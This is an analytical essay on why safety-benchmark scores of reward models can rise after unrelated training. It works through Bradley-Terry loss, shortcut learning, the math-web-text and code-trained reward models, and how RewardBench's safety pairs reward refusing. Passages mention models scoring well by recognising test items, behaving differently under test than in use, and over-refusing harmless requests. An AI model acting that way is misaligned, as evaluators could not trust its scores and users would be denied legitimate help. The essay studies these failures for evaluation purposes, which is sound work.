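# When unrelated training raises safety benchmark scores, what has actually been learned

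## What pairwise safety tests measure and why a rise can mislead

A pairwise safety test is a set of prompts, each with a chosen response, which is labelled as better, and a rejected response. A model gets an item right when it scores the chosen response higher. Researchers mostly run these tests on reward models, which are language models that rate how good a response is with a single number. Developers use that number to pick the best of several candidate answers or to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, so a reward model's mistakes can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

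Scores on such tests sometimes rise after training that had no safety content. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model scored higher on safety after training on mathematics web pages. A model like that may have become a better judge of harm, or it may only have picked up something about how the test's good and bad answers are written, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

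### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method for training a reward model for language. The team started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on web text. A pretrained model used this way is called the backbone. They added one linear layer, with randomly initialized weights, to turn the backbone's internal representation of a prompt and response into a number. Then they asked people to pick the best of four responses and trained the reward model to score that response highest.

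Two responses are now the more common arrangement, and Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard way to learn from them. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then

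$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69; a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and 0.31; a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05. A pair's effect on the scores during training is proportional to one minus the probability, so it falls from a half at a gap of 0 to about a twentieth at a gap of 3. Once the scores are three points apart, the pair has little further effect, whichever feature separated them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and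 colleagues, 2020) argues that cross-entropy, the family of losses that includes Bradley-Terry, encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

Testing is cruder than training because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which $r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)$, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5, and random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) uses this measure. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Because only the order of the scores counts, a small change in scoring can change accuracy a lot when many pairs have nearly equal scores. For example, a 0.1 bonus for the shorter response would correct every pair in which the chosen response is shorter and trails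 by less than 0.1.

### One pair, three rules

Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's email without her noticing. The chosen response, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," is eight words long. The rejected response explains how to do it in 120 words.

Three invented reward models score this pair in different ways. The first gives a point only for a refusal phrase, so it scores the responses 1 and 0. The second subtracts 0.01 points per word, giving −0.08 and −1.20. The third bases its scores on some representation of what the intrusion would do to the neighbour, and also gives 1 and 0. All three rank the pair correctly with a gap of about one point, and a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

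Changing the items distinguishes the models. If the prompt comes from someone locked out of her own account and the two responses stay much the same, helping becomes the better answer, but the refusal model and the brevity model still pick the apology. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Lengthening the refusal in the neighbour example to 150 words, with a note on the law and a suggestion to talk to the neighbour, separates these two models. The refusal model still picks the refusal, while the brevity model switches to the instructions for breaking in, which are now shorter.

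Lambert and colleagues' safety section includes both dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests containing alarming words, which it should answer. This detects a model that prefers refusals everywhere, but not one that has learned which alarming words tend to come with which label.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. No number of further test images from the original source could have revealed this.

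### Artifact, shortcut and transfer

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define an artifact as an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ for which

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

that is, knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. In a pairwise test each response starts with a one-in-two chance of being the chosen one. If the shorter response is the chosen one in 70% of pairs, length and label meet the definition.

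Taken literally, this definition is too broad. It would count the word "wonderful" in a set of film reviews as an artifact, but as Ravuru and Srivastava observe, sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. It is more useful here to define an artifact narrowly, as a link between a surface cue and the correct label that comes from how a dataset was made. A surface cue is any feature of the wording, such as length, negation or a stock apology, that can be detected without understanding the content.

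Refusal phrases are partly a feature of the task and partly an artifact. A good answer to the email request does refuse, so part of the link between refusal phrases and better answers belongs to the task. But the link becomes perfect only if the dataset contains nothing but harmful requests or if every refusal opens with the same apology, and that part of the link is an artifact. Labelers' habits can also leave artifacts. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write summaries, it mostly copied whole sentences, and they suspected that some labelers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

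A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that uses an artifact in the data in place of the intended judgement. A model can also ignore an artifact. Ravuru and Srivastava found an example in MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of one label by ten, yet neither of the two models they tested relied on this pattern. Finding an artifact in a safety test is therefore reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't show that a model uses one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, agreeable tone and flattery as the usual shortcuts in reward models. If a reward model relies on one of these, its accuracy drops sharply on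 new pairs where the cue no longer goes with the chosen response.

Transfer is an improvement in one skill caused by training on something else. To demonstrate it, a study must show that the skill improved, not just the score, and that the training caused the improvement. Showing the cause requires a control training, which is a comparison run with the same amount and kind of training on different data. Shortcuts can also transfer between tasks. A model that learns to favour short answers in one dataset may favour them in the next, and this may raise its safety score even though no judgement of harm has transferred.

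### Six explanations of a rise

Say a reward model gets 60% on a safety test, goes through some training without safety content, and then gets 66%.

A model whose safety score rises after unrelated training may have become better at judging harm. Practice at step-by-step reasoning could plausibly help it recognize that a bland-looking answer would lead to someone's injury. Or the model may have improved in general, reading prompts more accurately and spotting the worse response more often, which would make safety items easier along with everything else. There is some reason to expect safety scores to follow general ability, since Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models do better on their benchmark and that the choice of backbone matters most in some subject areas.

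A less obvious possibility is that the backbone could already make the judgement before the reward model was trained. A reward model starts with a layer of random weights that turns the backbone's output into a score, so its first benchmark result may reflect very little of what the backbone represents. Almost any training that teaches this layer to score good answers higher could improve the result, even if the training data supplied very little of the judgement.

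The fourth possible explanation is surface cues. The training may have led the model to favour brevity, formality or apology, and the chosen responses happen to have more of that trait. The fifth is that the model recognises the item as a test. Safety benchmarks are public and their items have a recognisable style, often a blunt request for something terrible with no context. A model can learn to favour the cautious answer to such text without assessing the request. This is a bigger worry with chatbots, which can behave one way under test and another in use, than with reward models, which only score responses.

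Finally, the rise may be due to chance. RewardBench's safety section has 740 prompts, so at an accuracy near 60%, random variation in which prompts were included gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. Selecting the best of several checkpoints can inflate the score further. If a model's accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points and no trend, the best of ten will score about 3 points above the average, which is half the rise in the example.

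These explanations make different predictions about new items:

| Explanation | Fresh pairs made the same way | Pairs whose wording favours the worse answer | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement of harm | Gain holds | Gain holds | Little change on tasks where no harm is at stake |
| Better general ability | Gain holds | Gain mostly holds | Similar gains on factual and reasoning tasks |
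| Judgement already in the backbone | Gain holds | Gain holds | Control training on other data gives much the same gain |
| Surface cues | Gain holds | Gain vanishes or becomes a loss | A classifier given only the cue also scores well |
| Recognition of a test | Gain holds if the items still look like a test | Depends on whether these look like a test too | Gain vanishes when the same requests come in everyday form |
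| Noise or selection | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Repeat runs from new random starts disagree |

Testing on new pairs made the same way is the easiest check to run, but it rules out little besides noise. Pairs in which the wording doesn't give away the right answer are more informative. *DynaCF* (2026) makes such pairs from existing items. It rewords the chosen response to change its formatting, length or tone but not its content, leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged, and scores the pair again. If the reworded response now scores below the rejected one, the preference depended on the wording. If it still scores higher, this rules out only the cues that the rewording changed. The method also depends on the edits changing nothing else, and Ravuru and Srivastava, who use similar edits, concede that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text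 fixed.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Of the six points gained in the example, three might come from picking the best checkpoint, two from a preference for shorter answers and one from better reading comprehension. The reward model may also now rank harmful answers lower because training brought out judgement the backbone already had. Whether training created that judgement or brought it out hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the reward model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that training on mathematics teaches safety.

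Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. This seems right as advice on what to test first, but it would be too harsh as a conclusion about the model, and they accept that networks can acquire such abilities.

### Why conduct can stay the same

A reward model affects the answers users get only by selecting among candidate answers or by helping to train a chatbot. A shortcut that determines its choice in every test pair may make no difference in either use.

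Suppose a chatbot drafts sixteen answers to a question about combining two medicines, and the reward model that gives a point for refusal phrases picks one. Three of the answers leave out an important warning, but none is a refusal, so none earns the point. The reward model therefore ranks them as it did before it acquired the refusal bonus, and the user gets the same answer as before. If a developer instead trains the chatbot against this reward model, the chatbot's behaviour may well change, but towards apologising to people locked out of their own accounts instead of helping them.

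Malik and colleagues call accuracy on such benchmarks necessary but "not sufficient" for good reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results when the reward model picked among sixteen candidate answers. The relationship was much weaker with reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, and some top scorers did worse when they were built on a different model family from the chatbot. None of the seven tasks in the selection experiment tested safety, so even the 0.87 correlation is not evidence about harm.

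Chatbots that take a safety test directly have the same gap between score and behavior. A chatbot that has learned to refuse prompts worded like those in the test will score well, but it can still answer the same request when a user words it differently.

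## A reward model trained on mathematics web pages scores higher on safety

Fan and colleagues estimate that using a GPT-4-class model to write and rank the answers in ten common preference datasets would cost about $5,700. They wanted to find out how much of what a reward model learns from ranked answers it could learn from unranked web pages instead. They trained on mathematics because it separates cleanly from the other subjects on the benchmark. Safety was a side question, and they reported it separately because earlier work suggested that training a model to reason can make it less safe.

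### How web text becomes preference pairs

Fan and colleagues joined the pages of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text, into one stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first 512 tokens of each chunk are the prompt and the other 1,024 are the response. One page gives the floor dimensions and diagonal of a room, asks for its height, and then lists ten similar problems about boxes. A prompt might stop halfway down such a list, and the right response would be the rest of it.

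The rejected responses come from the other chunks in the same training batch. With a batch of 32, the reward model scores all 32 continuations against each of the 32 prompts. For each prompt, the true continuation counts as chosen and the other 31 count as rejected, which makes 992 comparisons per batch. If $x_i$ is the prompt from chunk $i$, $y_i$ its true continuation and $B$ the batch size, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all of these comparisons:

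$$L_{\text{BT}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_j)\big).$$

They then add a small penalty on large scores, which they call centering:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + c \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[ r(x_i,y_i)^2 + \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x_i,y_j)^2 \Big], \qquad c = 0.01.$$

The penalty is there because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so their overall level can drift, and because training on noisy pairs can widen those gaps. This causes trouble when a reward model picks the best of many answers, since a single abnormally high score determines the choice. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the reward model trained without centering chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, and eventually did worse than random choice.

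Training used 11 million tokens, which is very little text by the standards of language models. This made about 7,200 chunks, or roughly 220 updates at a batch size of 32. The data has no labels marking answers as harmful or harmless.

### Gains at the peak

Most of the experiments start from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that has not been trained to follow instructions. The test is RewardBench 2, whose six subsets cover mathematics, safety, factual accuracy, precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues average the six without weighting them by size, so the 183 mathematics items together count as much as the 450 safety items.

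Fan and colleagues report these rises, in percentage points, over the same reward model before training:

| Training set-up | Mathematics | Safety | Other four subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 32 (main set-up) | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 32, a different mathematics collection | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
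| Batch of 32, breaks only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Batch of 32, no centering | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Mathematics scores improve most, as expected, and improve more with larger batches. Safety scores rise in every row but don't rise steadily with batch size, and the best result is at a batch size of 16. The difference between +8.3 and +5.4 is 13 items out of 450. Centering helped a lot on GSM8K but makes almost no difference to safety.

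All of these figures are peaks, the highest values each score reached during training, and the peaks in a row seem to come from different moments. In the row where breaks fall only between sentences, if the three peaks came from one checkpoint and the figure for the other four subsets is their plain mean, the average gain at that checkpoint would be about 3.4 points. The best average gain was 0.8. So when the safety score peaked in that run, something else had probably dropped, and no single reward model had all the gains in the row.

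Picking the peak also favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Even without that selection, scores on 450 items can vary considerably by chance. If training changes the outcome on 30% of the safety items, some for the better and some for the worse, the net change has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Gains of +1.7 and +3.4 could then easily be noise, +5.4 is borderline, and only +8.3 is well above what chance would be likely to produce.

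Safety scores rose in all six runs, but the runs appear to share a starting point. If the untrained model happened to do badly on safety, every run would show a gain, so six gains may not be much stronger evidence than one.

### A random starting point

Because the scoring layer starts with random weights, a reward model's accuracy before training depends partly on the random seed. Fan and colleagues tried five seeds with the Llama backbone and got an average accuracy on RewardBench 2 of about 26%, close to chance, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. Their main run gained 7.7 points to finish at 36.2%, so it started near 28.5%, and its seed was not unusually bad overall.

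Safety scores could behave differently, because the structure of safety items makes an untrained model erratic. Flipping the sign of every weight in the scoring layer reverses every ranking, and with random weights both rankings are equally likely. Expected accuracy is therefore 50% on a test with two answers per item, whatever the backbone represents, but it needn't be 25% with four answers. An answer that the backbone represents very differently from the other three will tend to rank either first or last, so it ranks first up to half the time.

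Each RewardBench 2 safety item has one response that declines the request and three that comply. If the backbone separates refusals from compliance at all clearly, some random seeds will rank the refusal first on most items and others will rank it last. The starting safety score could then be far above or below the chance level of 25%, and a reward model that happened to start with a bias against refusals would score higher just by losing that bias. The seed experiment covers only the average of the six subsets, where such swings partly cancel.

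Control runs would resolve much of the uncertainty about what raised the safety score. One could use the same algorithm on cookery pages or novels, and another could keep the mathematics but mark a random continuation as the chosen one. Fan and colleagues compare two collections of web text, but both are mathematical, so their results can't show that mathematics mattered. They don't really claim that it did, describing the method as suited to any kind of text and mathematics as a convenient testbed. Their results are evidence that learning to recognise the right continuation raises a safety score. That is less striking than a finding that training on mathematics improves safety, but perhaps more useful to someone building reward models.

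### What a mismatched continuation can teach

Unlike in ordinary preference data, every continuation in a batch appears once as the chosen response, with its own prompt, and 31 times as a rejected response, with other prompts. A cue that depends on the response alone therefore can't help the model tell chosen responses from rejected ones.

To see why, suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and gives each continuation a fixed score $f(y)$, for example by length or tone. Any two continuations $y_i$ and $y_j$ meet twice, once with each as the right answer. Writing $d = f(y_i) - f(y_j)$, their joint contribution to the loss is

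$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. The best that a model of this kind can do is to give every continuation the same score. Training on these pairs gives a reward model no reason to like short answers, formal answers or apologies as such, and it pushes against any liking of that sort that the random layer began with.

This is a point in favour of the method, and it makes one version of the surface-cue explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out cues that involve the prompt. Two pieces of mathematical text may share variable names, notation or a numbered list, and a model can match these without following the argument. It can also use the point where the prompt and continuation meet. If a prompt breaks off after "the diagonal of the", only a few of the 32 continuations will begin with words that fit.

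Fan and colleagues tested the effect of the join by allowing breaks only between sentences, and the safety gain fell from +5.4 to +1.7 points. They attribute the drop to the wrong continuations becoming too easy to reject. When breaks can fall anywhere, neighbouring chunks in a batch often come from the same page, so they make plausible wrong answers. Keeping sentences whole means discarding many passages, which leaves the batch with chunks from unrelated pages. This explanation may well be right, but the change also removed the grammatical clue at the join, added an end marker to every sentence and let the prompt length vary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the drop.

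It is also unclear why learning to recognise which response follows from a prompt should help with safety items. If a prompt asks how to break into an email account, instructions follow from it at least as naturally as a refusal does. A reward model that had learned only relevance might therefore be expected to move towards the harmful answers. The safety score rose anyway, which suggests that something else changed too. The model may have lost a bias against refusals, become better at reading in general, or begun to use judgement that the backbone had from the start.

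### An earlier use of mismatched answers

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already used answers from other prompts in reward modelling for a different purpose. In *RRM*, they added these answers to ordinary preference data to stop reward models from relying on cues that don't depend on the prompt. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of their 700,000 ranked pairs.

For each prompt, they added the four responses from two other examples. A response written for the prompt counted as better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts counted as tied. This gives 14 new comparisons for every original pair. They sampled half of these, kept the ones where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, and retrained on a total of 2.4 million examples.

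On RewardBench, the retrained model's safety accuracy was 83.9%, against 78.5% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy was also higher on difficult chat items (65.6% against 51.5%) but lower on reasoning (90.6% against 94.6%). To check their explanation, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model. Each model then picked from candidate answers, some of which contained the phrase. The ordinary model picked answers with the phrase more often than the retrained one did.

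So adding off-topic answers can raise a safety score by about five points, close to the rise that Fan and colleagues found, but the causes may differ. Liu and colleagues' training data still contained human and model preferences, including a dataset about safety, and the off-topic answers may only have removed cues that obscured what the model learned from those preferences. Fan and colleagues trained without such preferences, so this explanation could apply to their result only if the backbone supplied them.

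The rules also pose a safety risk. Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected response is acceptable, so they rank it above an off-topic one. When the prompt is a harmful request, the rejected response may be the harmful instructions, which the rule then ranks above a harmless off-topic response.

Later results were mixed. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) retrained RRM on another preference dataset, using three backbones and two reward-model designs. Across the six combinations, safety accuracy differed from ordinary training by −2.8, +3.8, +1.3, +4.4, +5.6 and −0.1 points. The average is about +2, but a team that ran only one combination could have reported a clear success or a small failure. Fan and colleagues' detailed safety figures come from one backbone with one seed.

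### Judgement the backbone already had

If the backbone can distinguish good answers from bad ones before reward training, a better backbone should raise scores more than the web text does. The available results give this some support. After nearly the same training, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 36.2% on RewardBench 2, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, averaged 46.2%. That 10-point gap is larger than the 7.7 points that training added to the Llama model's score. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0%.

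Fan and colleagues also mention that the instruction-tuned backbones scored higher before any reward training, and that more comparisons per batch then helped very little. This would be expected if the backbones had already learned much of the judgement. But the starting score could be high even if the random layer has no bias towards good answers. Instruction tuning may make the good answer stand further apart from the other three, and with four answers per item, this alone raises the expected score of a random layer.

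The comparison's weakness is that Llama and Qwen models differ in much more than instruction tuning. Malik and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by building reward models on Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which come from the same pretrained model but had different later training. They found that abilities from that later training seemed to carry over into the reward models. Mathematics was one of the subjects where the choice of starting model mattered most. The result for safety was less clear, because one of their two preference datasets noticeably improved it.

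The paper on the web-text method does not report safety scores for all four backbones before and after training. Its appendix ranks the four finished reward models only by average accuracy. Training both Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version would show how much the instruction tuning contributed to the safety scores.

### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Fan and colleagues write that their gains are "not merely benchmark artifacts", since their reward models also improve mathematical performance when used to select answers or train another model. This is the right kind of evidence for the mathematics gains, though it is weaker than it looks. It doesn't bear on the safety gains.

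In the training experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each problem, and the Qwen-based reward model scored them. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. When Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the untrained reward model, which still had its random layer, accuracy reached 39.9%.

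| Model in training, and test | Before | With untrained reward model | With trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 26.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.7 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the learned reward drives the improvement, since the trained version scores higher in all four comparisons. The margins are only 0.7 to 2.1 points, and each figure comes from the best of five passes through the training data. In the most impressive case, 13.1 of the 15.2 points came without any reward training. Experiments elsewhere have produced similar gains with random rewards, so a control is especially important here.

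Fan and colleagues also test the reward model outside mathematics by having it select answers. A chatbot writes up to 32 answers, the reward model picks one, and the score is the accuracy of its picks. They describe two of the four tasks, Toxigen and IFEval, as safety-focused, and their project page also lists both under safety. IFEval doesn't belong there because it checks whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a required format, and a chatbot could follow all of them while explaining how to poison someone.

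Toxigen is more relevant. It consists of machine-written statements, many of them indirectly hateful, and the chatbot has to answer yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. In some comparisons on this task, the Qwen-based reward model beat at least one of Skywork's reward models, which were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

This result carries some weight because the candidate answers are single words, so length, tone and apology can't help. Every statement has the same two candidate answers, so a reward model that always preferred "no" would be right only on the harmless statements. To do well, it has to use the statement. It might still rely on cues in the wording, such as the mention of a particular group, and recognising hatred is only part of deciding which requests to refuse. The result also doesn't show where the ability came from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can answer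 the question itself when prompted, so we need to know how well it does without the mathematics training. The safety gains reported in detail on RewardBench 2 come from the Llama backbone, for which Fan and colleagues describe weaker results on the tasks outside mathematics.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a selection test that gives much more direct evidence about safety. They had a chatbot write several answers to each of a set of harmful and benign prompts from WildGuardTest, and let reward models choose among them. Their own reward model, whose training data included answers that a language model had deliberately made better or worse in one respect, chose fewer harmful answers than RRM did, and chose refusals to benign prompts about as often. A reward model that merely favored refusals would have chosen more of them for benign prompts too. Running the same test on the mathematics-trained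 reward models would take few resources.

### A reward model trained only on code

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a second example of training without safety content, from a very different starting point. They collected 52,574 pairs of programs in which one passed every test for a problem and the other failed at least one. They also added mismatched examples, roughly 30% of the data, in which the rejected program solves a different problem. They then further trained three Skywork reward models that already scored general answers well, so no randomly initialized layer had to be trained.

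The table gives accuracy before and after the code training on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models:

| Size of reward model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| 4 billion | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
| 8 billion | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

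Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgement in general. The chat and mathematics scores support this conclusion, and so does the breakdown by difficulty. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on RM-Bench's hard items, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, but only 0.7 on the easy items, where the better answer does. A growing preference for elaborate answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

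Safety scores barely changed. The largest model had only 3.5 points left to gain, so its result provides almost no evidence about transfer. The smallest model's result is slightly more informative, because its errors fell by about 16% on chat and 12% on mathematics. A similar reduction on safety would have added about one point, and it gained 0.2. That difference is too small to count as evidence that judging code does nothing for safety.

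Training on mismatched programs did make the reward models much better at telling whether an answer belongs to its prompt. Zhu and colleagues measured this by AUC, here the probability that the reward model scores a random correct program above a random wrong or mismatched one. AUC rose from 0.911 without mismatched examples in training to 0.990 with 30% of them, and raising the share to 50% added nothing. These reward models' safety scores hardly changed, even though the web-text method trains the same skill.

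The models also favoured longer answers. The failing programs that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. The correct programs it ranked last were about half as long as the wrong ones it ranked last. Zhu and colleagues don't establish whether the preference came from the code training or from the original Skywork model. On a safety test where the better answer is usually a short refusal, this bias could lower the score even if the model's judgement had improved.

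The contrast with Fan and colleagues fits the idea that unrelated training helps most when the scoring layer is still random, but it can't confirm it, because the two studies also differ in data, benchmarks and room for improvement. A better test would be to take a general reward model that scores about 70% on safety, continue training it on mathematics or code, and see whether its safety score rises or falls.

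## What the safety pairs in RewardBench give away

A safety score depends on the test pairs as well as the reward model. In most of RewardBench's safety pairs, one response refuses and the other complies, and Lambert and colleagues describe where the responses came from. With this information, we can work out what a reward model could score without judging harm at all.

### Where the pairs came from

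The safety section has 740 pairs in five subsets. Two of them, Refusals Dangerous and Refusals Offensive, have 100 pairs each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote their prompts, starting from human-written examples. GPT-3.5 also wrote the chosen responses, which are all refusals. Lambert and colleagues preferred it to GPT-4 because its refusals were more varied and detailed. The rejected responses all come from Dolphin, an uncensored version of the Mistral 7B model, and people checked that each one was dangerous or offensive.

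Two more subsets use XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023 to find chatbots that refuse too readily. In 250 pairs the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless. For example, a novelist asks how best to describe an assassination, and the chosen response gives writing advice while the rejected one refuses. In the other 154 pairs the prompt is harmful and the chosen response refuses.

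The XSTest responses come from a mixture of chatbots, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Dolphin. If none of them refused a prompt, Lambert and colleagues used the fixed sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" as the refusal. If none of them complied, they sometimes wrote the compliant response themselves. They left 46 of the 200 harmful prompts out of the test because no chatbot, not even Dolphin, had complied and writing the harmful text by hand wasn't feasible.

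The last subset has 136 prompts from Do Not Answer, a collection of questions that a responsible chatbot shouldn't answer. The rejected response is one that Do Not Answer labels harmful. The chosen response is harmless, but it needn't be a refusal.

### A rule that always refuses

A rule that gives a refusal 1 point and any other response 0 gets all 354 pairs right in the two Refusals subsets and the harmful part of XSTest, but all 250 harmless XSTest pairs wrong. On Do Not Answer it gets at most 136 right, so its total is at most 490 out of 740, or 66.2%.

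The table compares this rule with four models. Zephyr-beta and Tülu 2 are chatbots, which Lambert and colleagues score by how much training raised the probability of each response. The Beaver model is the harm model from a project that trained separate models for helpfulness and harm. ArmoRM had the highest overall score on RewardBench at the time. The last column is calculated from the subset scores and sizes.

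| Rule or model | Dangerous (100) | Offensive (100) | XSTest, harmful (154) | XSTest, harmless (250) | Do Not Answer (136) | All 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the refusal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | up to 100 | up to 66.2 |
| Zephyr-beta 7B | 30.0 | 32.0 | 61.7 | 97.6 | 62.5 | 65.7 |
| Beaver 7B cost model | 99.0 | 100 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 70.6 | 84.5 |
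| ArmoRM 8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 90.5 |

Zephyr-beta and the always-refuse rule both average about 66%, but they make opposite mistakes. Zephyr-beta prefers Dolphin's harmful answer in about 70% of the Dangerous and Offensive pairs, and it almost never prefers a refusal when the request is harmless. This difference is visible in the subset scores but not in the average.

The Beaver model comes closest to following the always-refuse rule. It is nearly perfect when refusing is right, but it also prefers the refusal for about two thirds of the harmless prompts. Its 76.5% on Do Not Answer suggests that a fair number of the chosen responses there are not plain refusals. If the always-refuse rule also scored 76.5% on that subset, the rule's total would be about 62%.

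The paper's averages differ from those in the last column. Lambert and colleagues give the Beaver model 81.8% and Zephyr-beta 61.0%. For all four models, the published average matches the subset scores only if the sizes of the two XSTest subsets are swapped, so that the harmless prompts count as 154 items and the harmful ones as 250. This is probably a mistake in the weights, and it matters here because it rewards refusing more. With the swapped weights, the always-refuse rule could score 79.2%, higher than about two thirds of the models in the paper's safety results.

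### A small shift towards refusing

Subset scores make it easy to spot a model that refuses everything, but a smaller shift toward refusal is harder to see. Zephyr-alpha and Zephyr-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and RewardBench attributes alpha's higher safety score to the removal of refusals from beta's data. Weighted by the listed subset sizes, alpha's safety score is 76.6%, 11 points higher than beta's. Alpha does better on all four subsets with harmful prompts and scores only 0.8 points lower on the harmless XSTest prompts.

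A constant bonus for refusals could produce much the same pattern in those subset scores as better judgement would. If a model starts with a strong preference for complying, its scores for refusals can rise a long way before it begins to refuse harmless requests, so the gains appear before the losses.

One way to deal with this is to remove the general preference before measuring anything. For each XSTest pair, take the difference between the two scores,

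$$d(x) = r(x, y_{\text{refuse}}) - r(x, y_{\text{comply}}).$$

A constant bonus for refusals adds the same amount to every $d$. This changes the accuracy, which depends on whether $d$ is above or below zero, but not how the prompts rank by $d$. The AUC therefore stays the same, since it is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a larger $d$ than a random harmless one. The always-refuse rule has $d = 1$ for every prompt, so its AUC is 0.5, which is chance. If unrelated training raises a reward model's accuracy on XSTest but not this AUC, the model has only come to favor refusals more.

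### Rules that use the wording of the prompt

A slightly cleverer rule is to prefer the refusal only when the prompt contains an alarming word, such as "kill" or "bomb". On RewardBench this gains almost nothing, because Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless prompts to contain such words. The rule still gets nearly all 250 of them wrong and may also miss harmful prompts with mild wording, so its score would be about 66% at best.

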